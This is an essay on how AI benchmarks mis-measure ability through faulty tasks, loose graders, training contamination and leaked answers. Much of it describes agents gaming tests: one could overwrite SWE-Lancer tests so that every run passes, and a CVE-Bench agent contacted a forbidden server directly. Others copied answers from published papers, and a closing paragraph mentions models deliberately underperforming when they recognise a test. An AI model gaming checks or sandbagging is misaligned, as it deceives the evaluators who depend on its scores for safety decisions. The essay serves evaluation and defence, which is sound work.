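People often judge a task's difficulty by how many models fail it, but models fail broken tasks however easy the underlying problem is. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are so faulty that no honest solution can pass. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 55 tasks, 18% of which are broken. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only 14 or 15, about two thirds of which are broken. Guo measured the same effect in ImageNet, where stricter filters left a larger share of wrong labels.

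Aggarwal and Hu found this pattern in SWE-bench Verified. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models concluded that some reasonable, correct solution would fail. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems on the leaderboard solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems solved.

The flags might only mark difficult tasks, so Aggarwal and Hu tested them by running code. They had a language model loosen the suspect requirements, then re-graded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour, and 61% passed. Loosening a fair test also lets more solutions pass, and when they made the same change to tasks without flags, 29% passed. Most of these passing solutions that they examined fixed the reported bug but missed a related case that the original test rightly checked.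 Counting every newly passing solution as correct would add 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks to each system's total, or up to 12 percentage points. The true loss is probably smaller, but correcting it could still move a model's score across a threshold.

Some faults are more common in difficult work because the grader has more to get right. Ballon and colleagues graded the same answers with two graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. Mathematicians checked a sample of the disagreements over GPT-5's answers and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by faulty problems. But its mistakes didn't all lower scores. On the hardest quarter, it scored two of the five models higher than GPT-5 mini did.

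Scores on longer tasks can also be too low when an agent must pass many checks, because any one of them may wrongly reject correct work. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes the successor to OSWorld, in which a typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours and the grader checks many separate points. An agent completes a task in full only if it passes every check. Suppose a task has 20 checks and each independently rejects correct work 1% of the time. A flawless agent would fail the task about 18% of the time. The benchmark also reports a partial score, which would fall by about one percentage point on average if the checks had equal weight.

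Zhu and colleagues advise looking for easy tasks that every agent fails, which is a low-effort way to find broken ones. This works only if someone has judged the tasks' difficulty without looking at the models' results.

### When is ambiguity unfair?

A test can fairly check behavior that the instructions don't spell out. If a bug report states that a function rounds 2.5 down to 2 when it should round up to 3, a careful programmer will also check other numbers ending in .5, and a test may do the same. Aggarwal and Hu consider a test fair if it would pass every correct fix written by competent programmers who know the project and have read the description, but haven't seen the tests or the original solution.

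One scale rates a task from 1 to 4 by how much its tests require beyond the task description. At 1, the tests check only what the description states, and at 2, they also check what a careful reader would infer. A task scores 3 if its tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as the exact wording of an error message. It scores 4 if the tests depend on details of how the programmer wrote the solution, which would include the function name in pylint-4551.

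A test gets a 3 if it rejects a single reasonable solution, even if most programmers would do what the test requires. An unfair test may therefore have little effect on scores. Both judging models flagged four tasks in the validation sample that people had considered fine and nearly all the leading systems had solved. One of these tasks required a list in a particular order, which the systems generally produced anyway.

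The surrounding code can settle what a description leaves open, so OpenAI gave the AI agents that reviewed SWE-Bench Pro access to each project's files. That code can also make a test look worse. In the Django example, studying how the form treats other invalid dates would lead a programmer away from "0-0-0".

Reviewers also disagree about what a competent person would infer. One OSWorld instruction is to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right. One of the two Epoch AI reviewers thought this could mean moving either the box or its text, and the other thought it more naturally meant the text. On some slides the boxes were also grouped, and one reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous while the other guessed the intended answer. They found that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code better were less likely to judge an instruction fatally ambiguous. A reviewer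 from outside the field may therefore discard fair tasks.

Epoch AI also observed that people often give assistants vague instructions, so guessing what they mean is a useful skill. How much a wrong guess should count in a risk assessment depends on the danger being assessed. Someone misusing a model can notice the misunderstanding and rephrase the request, so a benchmark that allows only one guess understates the help that person could get. An agent working for hours without supervision may have nobody to correct it, in which case misunderstanding an instruction limits what it can do.

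## How can a model pass a test without having the skill?

Some faults raise scores by letting a model pass without the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues name two conditions that together rule this out. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has that skill. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

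A test might require a model to break into a server and copy out a secret phrase. If someone has left the phrase in a public folder, the model can find it without breaking in. The grader correctly records that the model produced the phrase, but the task no longer requires hacking, so task validity fails. If the grader accepts any phrase of the right length, the model can pass without finding the real one, so outcome validity fails. Both conditions can also fail in ways that make a model with the skill fail the test, when the task is impossible or the grader rejects valid solutions.

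### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for benchmarks in which a model uses tools over many steps. They drew on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience building benchmarks.

The checklist has three parts. Its ten checks on task validity include keeping the reference answers out of the agent's reach and clearing leftover data between tasks. The checks on outcome validity depend on the grader. If the grader searches a reply for a phrase, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If it compares a system's final state with a target, a trivial change shouldn't be enough to match the target. Thirteen checks cover reporting, including whether the benchmark's builders give confidence intervals and estimate the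 effect of faults they couldn't remove.

Of ten well-known benchmarks, seven failed at least one check on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. These counts mix small gaps with severe ones. MLE-bench, the collection of data-science competitions, failed on task validity only because its instructions don't specify the versions of tools such as Python. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could rewrite the tests. Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Meta used for Code World Model, passed every check on both kinds of validity.

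### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's written rules while it looks up and changes records in a database. The original release has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. At the end of the conversation, the grader compares the database with a target state. In some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for required text.

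Some customers ask for something that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops at once also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. Zhu and colleagues found that doing nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that recites the whole database passes 40% and 9.6%, because in a few more tasks the grader only looks for text that the database contains.

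For comparison, they cite a score of 35% on the airline tasks for an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The project page for *τ-bench* lists GPT-4o at 42%, which would put it slightly ahead of an agent that does nothing, at 38%. The page also gives a stricter figure, the chance that an agent succeeds in all four attempts at a task. On that measure GPT-4o scores 20% and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 22.5%. The idle agent still scores 38%, higher than both, because the measure was designed to reward reliability and an idle agent behaves the same way every time.

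Real agents do act, often wrongly, so the 38% that an idle agent scores is not the amount by which τ-bench overstates their ability. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, lists DeepSeek R1 at 10%, or five tasks out of 50. DeepSeek R1 must therefore have failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes. These tasks do measure something, because an agent fails them if it changes a booking that it should have left alone. But a pass doesn't show whether the agent understood the rule or gave up, and a weak model that often gives up can outscore a better one that tries.

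It's hard to say which kind of validity this breaks. If the task only requires leaving the database alone, the idle agent has solved it without any skill, and task validity fails. If the task requires dealing properly with the customer, the idle agent hasn't solved it, and the grader is wrong to pass it, which is a failure of outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues describe τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but on their score sheet they give it full marks for task validity and count the fault under outcome validity. They did mark down the task validity of WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, because an idle agent passes 4.4% of it. The totals of seven and seven therefore depend partly on how the reviewers classified each fault.

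### Tests that check too little, or that the agent can change

KernelBench tests whether models can write GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on graphics chips. The grader ran the model's kernel and a trusted version on the same random numbers and compared the results. It varied the numbers but not the data's shape or memory layout, so a kernel that worked for only one shape and layout could pass.

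In some tasks, the random numbers could not reveal a mistake. One function subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns zero would pass.

To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to expose them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on kernels that Robert Lange and colleagues had generated in an earlier project. The original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. All the kernels came from that one project, so the overstatement could be larger or smaller for other models.

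A language model acting as judge can also accept wrong answers. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge marked it correct. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading faults overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

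In SWE-Lancer, the agent worked on the same file system that held the tests. The builders had locked the tests with a password, but an agent could still replace them. It could swap in a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. This flaw isn't evidence that any published SWE-Lancer score came from tampering.

### How CVE-Bench credited attacks that had not happened

CVE-Bench measures hacking ability directly, so its faults bear closely on decisions about risk. *CVE-Bench* (2025) describes 40 publicly recorded flaws in web applications, taken from a US government database and all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. For each flaw, the builders set up an isolated working copy of the application and supplied a reference exploit, an attack known to succeed. In the "one-day" version of a task, the agent receives a description of the flaw; in the "zero-day" version,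 it must find the flaw itself. The agent passes by achieving one of eight standard goals, such as making the application unavailable.

One of these goals is to make the application send a request to a forbidden server. This matters in real attacks because an application can often reach machines that an outsider can't. The grader checked only whether the forbidden server had received a request. In trial runs, an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept passing a complex task that was meant to require building a malicious website. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the agent was on the same internal network as the forbidden server and had contacted it directly. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10 percentage points.

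The other major fault concerned time-based SQL injection. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. An attacker who can insert text into a query may not be able to see the database's reply, but can still get answers to yes-or-no questions by timing it. For example, the attacker can tell the database to wait five seconds if a password begins with "a". A slow response means yes, and by asking enough of these questions the attacker can work out the whole password.

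CVE-Bench's grader looked for the wait command, SLEEP, in the database's log. The log records the text of each query, including parts that the database never carries out. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a query that uses "and" to join a search for a user with a certain name to the SLEEP command. If no user has that name, the first condition is false, so the database skips SLEEP. The command still appears in the log, but there is no delay and the attacker learns nothing. The agent now has to extract data from a particular column of the database, which it can't do without a working attack. This change affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 points.

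Both reported falls are larger than the corrected tasks can explain. Nine tasks make up 22.5% of the benchmark, so an agent that had passed all nine unfairly would lose only 22.5 points. Three tasks make up 7.5%, which is less than the reported 10%. The rest of each fall may come from chance differences between runs or from other changes made at the same time. It is safer to say that the log check could inflate a score by up to 22.5 points. That is still more than the best agent's whole score in the original study, which was at most 13% according to the abstract of *CVE-Bench*.

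The builders also fixed smaller faults. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and in another the agent could open the administrator's page without a password. Several tasks used the same version of one application, which contained more than one of the flaws. The builders restricted each copy to prevent one setting from exposing all of them.

A reader of the announcement asked whether such shortcuts are a form of intelligence. An agent that finds a hole in its own test environment has shown an ability that matters for safety, and testers should record it. But if the agent contacted the forbidden server directly, the visit is not evidence that it can take control of a web application, which the task was meant to test.

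A loose grader is more likely to pass an agent by mistake when the agent gets many attempts. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes a hacking agent that rewrites its own scaffold after each failure, trying up to 16 versions on one target. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being wrongly passed, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false pass in 16 failed attempts is then 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. With ten attempts, the number Meta allowed in its hacking challenges, the chance is 40%. A test that allows many attempts therefore needs a much stricter grader.

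### What stronger tests did to the SWE-bench rankings

SWE-bench's tests can be too narrow to catch a wrong solution. One task involves a function in seaborn, a Python charting library, that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The function should handle missing data, but the test only covers pairs in which both values are missing. An IBM agent wrote code that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The code passed the test, but it fails whenever only one value in a pair is missing.

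Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, searched for such cases automatically. They had GPT-4o write more tests based on the issue, the code and the existing tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They then ran the new tests on the original programmer's fix and on every solution that had passed the old tests. When a solution behaved differently from the original fix, two of the researchers examined it by hand, because a valid solution may differ from the fix in ways that don't matter.

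The software that reads the test results also had a fault. When a result ran over two lines, the program could record a description of the test as its name. This caused errors in the test lists of more than half of the tasks, and some solutions passed that should have failed.

Yu and colleagues applied both corrections to two smaller versions of the benchmark, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, using the leaderboards of December 2024.

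| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Systems on the leaderboard | 44 | 45 |
| Wrong solutions that had passed | 176 | 169 |
| Positions that changed | 18 | 11 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55%, ahead of one called devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%. Most of the changes in rank were swaps between systems that were already close in the ranking. The 169 wrong solutions average fewer than four per system, a loss of about 0.75 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, the average loss was about 1.3 points.

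A correction of this size would rarely change a decision about risk. It is also much smaller than the effect of false rejects in the same benchmark, which Aggarwal and Hu estimate at up to 12 points. However, the method probably missed some wrong solutions, because it covers only tasks that at least one agent had already passed and used a single model to write the tests.

### Cheap checks that expose these faults

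The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Its true success rate p is zero, so the formula for the observed score, q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, reduces to b, the false-accept rate for inaction. Any score above zero needs an explanation. Zhu and colleagues include such a run in an example report for BIRD, the database benchmark, where the idle agent scored 0%. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, earned credit for publishing a trivial baseline, which used a search engine rather than an idle agent.

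An agent that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, shows how much of a score needs no understanding. With four equally likely options, random guessing scores 25%. For less familiar scoring rules the baseline can be surprisingly high. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline measure, F1, combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, with precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. If a model always answers "unsafe", recall is 1 and precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe. Calling that share π, the score is

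F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Wang and colleagues point out that balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer only 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

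A reference solver checks the opposite end of the scale by carrying out a known solution to every task. Its true success rate is 1, so the formula gives q = 1 − a, and any failure points to a broken task. Even if the solver passes every task, the grader may reject other correct solutions.

If a weak agent passes a hard task, the task may have a shortcut. Such a pass led the builders of CVE-Bench to notice that the agent could reach the forbidden server.

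These checks miss any shortcut that takes some effort. An idle agent would have scored zero on SWE-Lancer because it would not have touched the tests, and it would not have written a SLEEP command into a query. To find such faults, someone has to try to pass the test without doing the work, as Zhu and colleagues did when they built an agent that recites a database.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined how models earned 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran each benchmark grader on the saved work, traced whether the answer came from a computation the agent had carried out, compared the agent's final report with the result, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) satisfied all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 42.2% of 180 passes did.

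Those figures don't mean that the other passes were false. On Terminal-Bench, most of them failed the check because the result changed between runs, and a model that succeeds three times out of five has some of the skill. For a dangerous ability, even one real success in five may matter. Agents' Last Exam provides stronger evidence of false passes, because some work recorded as passing scored zero when the same grader marked it again. The method can also miss invented answers, because a made-up number looks like a computed one if the agent runs it through a program.

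### Repaired versions, and whether testers use them

Several of these benchmarks now have better versions. The maintainers of τ-bench direct users to a successor, τ²-bench, which includes code fixes. In March 2026 they released τ³-bench with corrected task sets, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, and they mark the original as outdated. Separately, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictions with the airline's rules. Princeton researchers made a cleaned set that keeps the other 26. Princeton HAL doesn't list passing by inaction among its reasons for excluding tasks, so anyone using the cleaned set should still test it with an agent that does nothing.

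OSWorld's developers repaired their tasks in 2025, and Yu and colleagues published their additional tests for SWE-bench. The findings on KernelBench and SWE-Lancer apply to the mid-2025 versions, and Zhu and colleagues caution that later revisions may give different results. CVE-Bench's corrections are in version 2.0, and Zhu, Kellermann and Kang plan to keep fixing bugs and adding tasks.

A repair helps only if testers adopt it. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast version of its main model, OpenAI still used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench. This is one of three benchmarks OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold for cybersecurity. Doing very well on all three is necessary but not sufficient to reach it. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical difficulties with the rest. Nine of the 40 have the faulty log check, so at least three of those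 were in the test.

The known faults in version 1.0 mostly raise scores, so they make OpenAI more likely to add safeguards than to omit them. OpenAI did treat GPT-5.5 Instant as High. But it also used the benchmark to compare the model with its predecessors, and a model that uses more of the shortcuts will look like a better hacker than it is.

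## How can one tell whether a model has seen or found the answers?

A model can give a correct answer without working it out. It may have seen the task or its solution in training, which researchers call contamination, or it may find the answer during the test, on the web or in a file that the testers left within reach. A better grader won't catch either problem, because the answer is correct. Finding an answer during the test usually leaves a trace in the record of the model's actions, but remembering one often doesn't, so researchers have to question the model, or change the task and see whether the score falls.

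### Passing tasks that skill cannot solve

OpenAI's first clue that GPT-5.2 might have seen the answers was that it solved 31 broken tasks, which OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, where the tests require a new parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django might have added edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1, in the change that the model was supposed to write.

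A high score on sound tasks could come from skill or from memory. But a model can rarely produce an arbitrary name through skill alone if it has no way to look it up, so passing a task that requires one points to memory. GPT-5.2 passed 31 such tasks, or 6.2% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It might have guessed some of the names from a project's conventions, but guessing all of them would take a lot of luck. If memory explains all 31 passes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, plus an unknown amount on the sound tasks.

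Contamination can also hide other faults in a benchmark. A model that remembers the name a test expects can pass even if the test wrongly rejects correct solutions that use a different name, so the two errors partly cancel in the model's score. A reviewer who takes any model's pass as proof that a task is fair will keep the broken task.

### Questioning the models

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified.

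1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model knew. It could reword its questions, change the model's general instructions, or supply the first words of the model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judging model recorded how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".
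4. For each strong case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in its questions.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

One of those examples is django-11099. Django accepted usernames ending in a line break because its pattern for checking them ended in a dollar sign, which also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with a stricter symbol. Gemini, given only the task's ID, described the bug, named the right file, and wrote out the new pattern with the correct line numbers. The ID contains only the project's name and the pull request number, so Gemini must have learned which bug that number referred to. The matching fix is weaker evidence, because many programmers would write the same one if told about the bug.

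Another published example is weaker evidence that a model has seen the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The benchmark task's fix deletes those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. It didn't publish how many tasks each model recognised, and the probe can't measure how many points contamination added, because a model might have solved a task without remembering the fix it can recite, or might remember which file to look in even if it recites nothing. OpenAI also chose models that answer without long reasoning, which are not always the versions whose scores companies advertise. Still, the result shows that the tasks had leaked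 into the training of models from three companies. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of this leak and because its re-audit had found faulty tests.

### How many points does memory add?

Researchers can estimate the effect by disguising the tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the code looked unfamiliar but behaved as before. They renamed files and functions consistently (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code, rewrote the part near the bug and reworded the description. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and across four models the fall ranged from 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest fall came from a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The new names caused most of the fall, while rewording the description alone lowered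 scores by at most two points.

The disguise might simply make the tasks harder. Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but not very strongly. If the disguise had cut the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

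The fall in score also reflects the model's familiarity with the project, not only contamination. Django is one of the best-known Python projects, and a model that knows its layout can find a bug faster even if it has never seen the task. In one case the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. Knowing Django is useful for work on Django, but it won't help a model with a company's private code.

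Chen and colleagues also had people reveal each task to the models piece by piece and check whether the models gave details they hadn't yet been told. They found signs of recall in more than 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of the patch or tests in more than 18%. The 18% figure is safer to rely on, because the 65% figure includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time on code from outside the benchmark.

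Another method is to compare a model's solutions with the reference answers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A Claude model estimated how likely it was that each solution came from memory, using signs such as a comment that matched the original. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models was suspected of memorization. At its main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is the better programmer, but weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score, because comparing solutions would not detect memory that only led the model to the right file.

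*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, similarly compared the models' successful fixes with the original ones and found that 44 of 204 shared no lines with them. The models also did no better on older bugs or more popular projects, though they probably would have if they were relying on memory. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared solutions in the same way, and both papers caution that such checks can't rule out memorisation.

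Finding a benchmark in the training data doesn't prove that contamination raised the model's score. Anthropic searched its training data for CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the questions with their answers. It then altered 100 questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memorization probably contributed little to their scores. For MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, Anthropic could write comparable variants for only a few questions, so it couldn't tell how much contamination mattered and left the score out of its report.

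### Answers found during the test

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require long web searches, so testers can't cut off the agent's internet access. If someone has posted the answers online, the agent may come across them. Anthropic screened for this, but in March 2026 an improved detector found cases that the earlier one had missed. The company corrected the scores in its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

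| Model and set-up | Newly flagged answers | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

For the single agents, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong. For the teams of agents, it blocked the leaked pages and ran the questions again. Opus 4.6 then got 8 of its 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11. Marking every flagged answer wrong therefore understates a model's ability, because a model that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question without it.

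Each of these corrections is less than one percentage point, too small to affect most decisions about risk. But they cover only what the first detector missed, so they don't show how much leaked answers would have raised the scores without any screening. Among the single-agent runs, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring set-up.

Leaks can matter far more on other benchmarks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 traces (records of agents' work) from 15 benchmarks. Their detector, HackDetect, uses GPT-5.5 to check for three things: a shortcut that the test left open, evidence that the agent used it, and credit from the grader for the result. It doesn't count cases where an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it.

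HackDetect flagged 431 traces, and 331 of them came from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Its research problems have solutions in published papers, and agents often found the paper and copied from it. The detector flagged 67% of the 494 successful runs there. It also flagged 24 of 36 traces from AutoLab, including one where the task was to write an efficient sorting method and the agent submitted a published one. No other benchmark exceeded 22%. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Shao and colleagues had preselected suspicious traces, so the rates for those five don't represent the full benchmarks.

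Some agents found answers in material the testers had left behind. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, public information about the project's history exposed the original fix. In another, the agent could read the hidden tests and the repaired code.

The detector's accuracy figures come from 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science traces. It flagged 31, and 29 of those were real copying, so its precision was 0.94. The labellers had found 38 cases of copying, so its recall was 0.76. That precision depends on copying being common, because the detector wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest solutions, or 17%. At that rate, on a benchmark where only 5% of runs involved copying, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. Its error rate is probably lower elsewhere, since it flagged none of 820 traces from five other sets of tasks, but 12 honest solutions are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

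Shao and colleagues also measured how much shortcuts raised scores in five cases where they had a fair comparison. The inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures describe individual cases, so it would be a mistake to subtract them from a benchmark's average. The 1.00 came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, which is a different fault from a model finding the answers. The case closest to looking up an answer is Frontier Science, where runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447.

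Whether looking up answers should count against a model depends on the threat being assessed. Someone who wants to repeat a published laboratory procedure can search the web too, so a model that finds the right paper and follows it is giving real help. A test of whether a model can discover unknown software flaws is different, because those flaws have no published answers to find. Testers can report scores with and without looking up answers, and use the one that matches the threat.

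### What the defences protect, and what secrecy costs

The easiest defence is a marker string, a unique line of text that builders put in a benchmark's files so that developers can recognise the files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends respecting these markers strictly and putting benchmarks behind a password. Anthropic's web crawler, for example, doesn't open password-protected pages. But a marker protects only the copies that carry it. The fixes in SWE-bench also appear in the code and release notes of the projects they came from, and Anthropic found that many of MMMU-Pro's images had reached its training data through textbooks and homework-help sites.

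Tasks newer than a model can't have been in its training. Comparing its scores on old and new tasks is also a simple test for contamination, provided the tasks are equally hard, which they often aren't. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the newer tasks, but nobody can say how much of that gap comes from memory rather than difficulty. *BenchChecker* (2026) offers some reassurance in cybersecurity, reporting that recent benchmarks show only limited differences in performance between flaws from before and after a model's training. The next model may train on the new tasks, however, and an agent with web access may find the published fix right away.

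Blocking websites helps keep a model from finding answers during the test, but testers can block only the pages they know about. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and people checked whatever it flagged. An improved detector later found three more cases. Where a task doesn't need the internet, cutting off access is safer, though the agent may still find answers in files inside the test environment.

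Private tasks protect against a model having seen the answers or finding them, as long as the tasks stay private. OpenAI now favours private tasks and points to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive. Testing can also expose private tasks, because if a model runs on its developer's computers, the questions have to be sent there.

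Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from checking its tasks for faults. Anthropic says that no independent party has validated its private finance benchmark, which has about 50 tasks. Such checks can find many faults even in a benchmark that is fairly free of contamination, as they did with SWE-Bench Pro. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because the same probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In July OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In a reply to the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider who had run a separate audit judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

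According to Tessl, a software company, SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, some of which are private. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that 731 are public. That leaves 1,134 tasks that outsiders can't inspect, and if the builders made them the same way, many probably have the same faults as the public ones.

An independent organisation can hold the private tasks instead of the developer. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the private puzzles itself. This keeps the answers away from the company with an interest in the score, but everyone else must trust the foundation's checks. Benchmark builders can reduce that dependence by publishing a random sample of the tasks. Outsiders can then use the sample to estimate the share of broken tasks in the hidden set. If a model does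 much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, it has probably seen the answers.

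## Can a benchmark with sound tasks still mislead?

A benchmark can still mislead even if reviewers have removed every broken task and no model has seen the answers. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability, which lowers its score, or the tasks may measure a different ability from the one the developer is worried about. Inspecting individual tasks won't find either problem, because each task is sound.

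### When testers get too little out of a model

Correcting for the grader's mistakes gives the share of tasks that a model solves under the test's conditions, but the same model might solve more with better tools or more time. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite rose tenfold in 2024, although only the scaffold (the software around the model) changed. Epoch AI notes alongside its *SWE-bench Verified* results that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a difference between an older score and a newer one may come partly from the scaffold.

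A small budget can have the same effect. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with people on a task that involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Independent reviewers of Anthropic's published evidence priced the tokens at $50 and the people's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. At those rates, the people's time would cost $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times as much as the tokens, though the cost of the graphics processor would narrow the gap.

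Equal spending may not be the right standard, because a real user would keep paying for more tokens as long as they improved the results. More usefully, the reviewers also suggested publishing how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score levels off well below the limit, the budget isn't holding the model back. If it is still climbing at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A single score at one budget can't show which is true, and the reviewers couldn't tell in this case, though they accepted Anthropic's overall finding on chemical and biological risk.

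A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. This is one reason METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### When the model declines to answer

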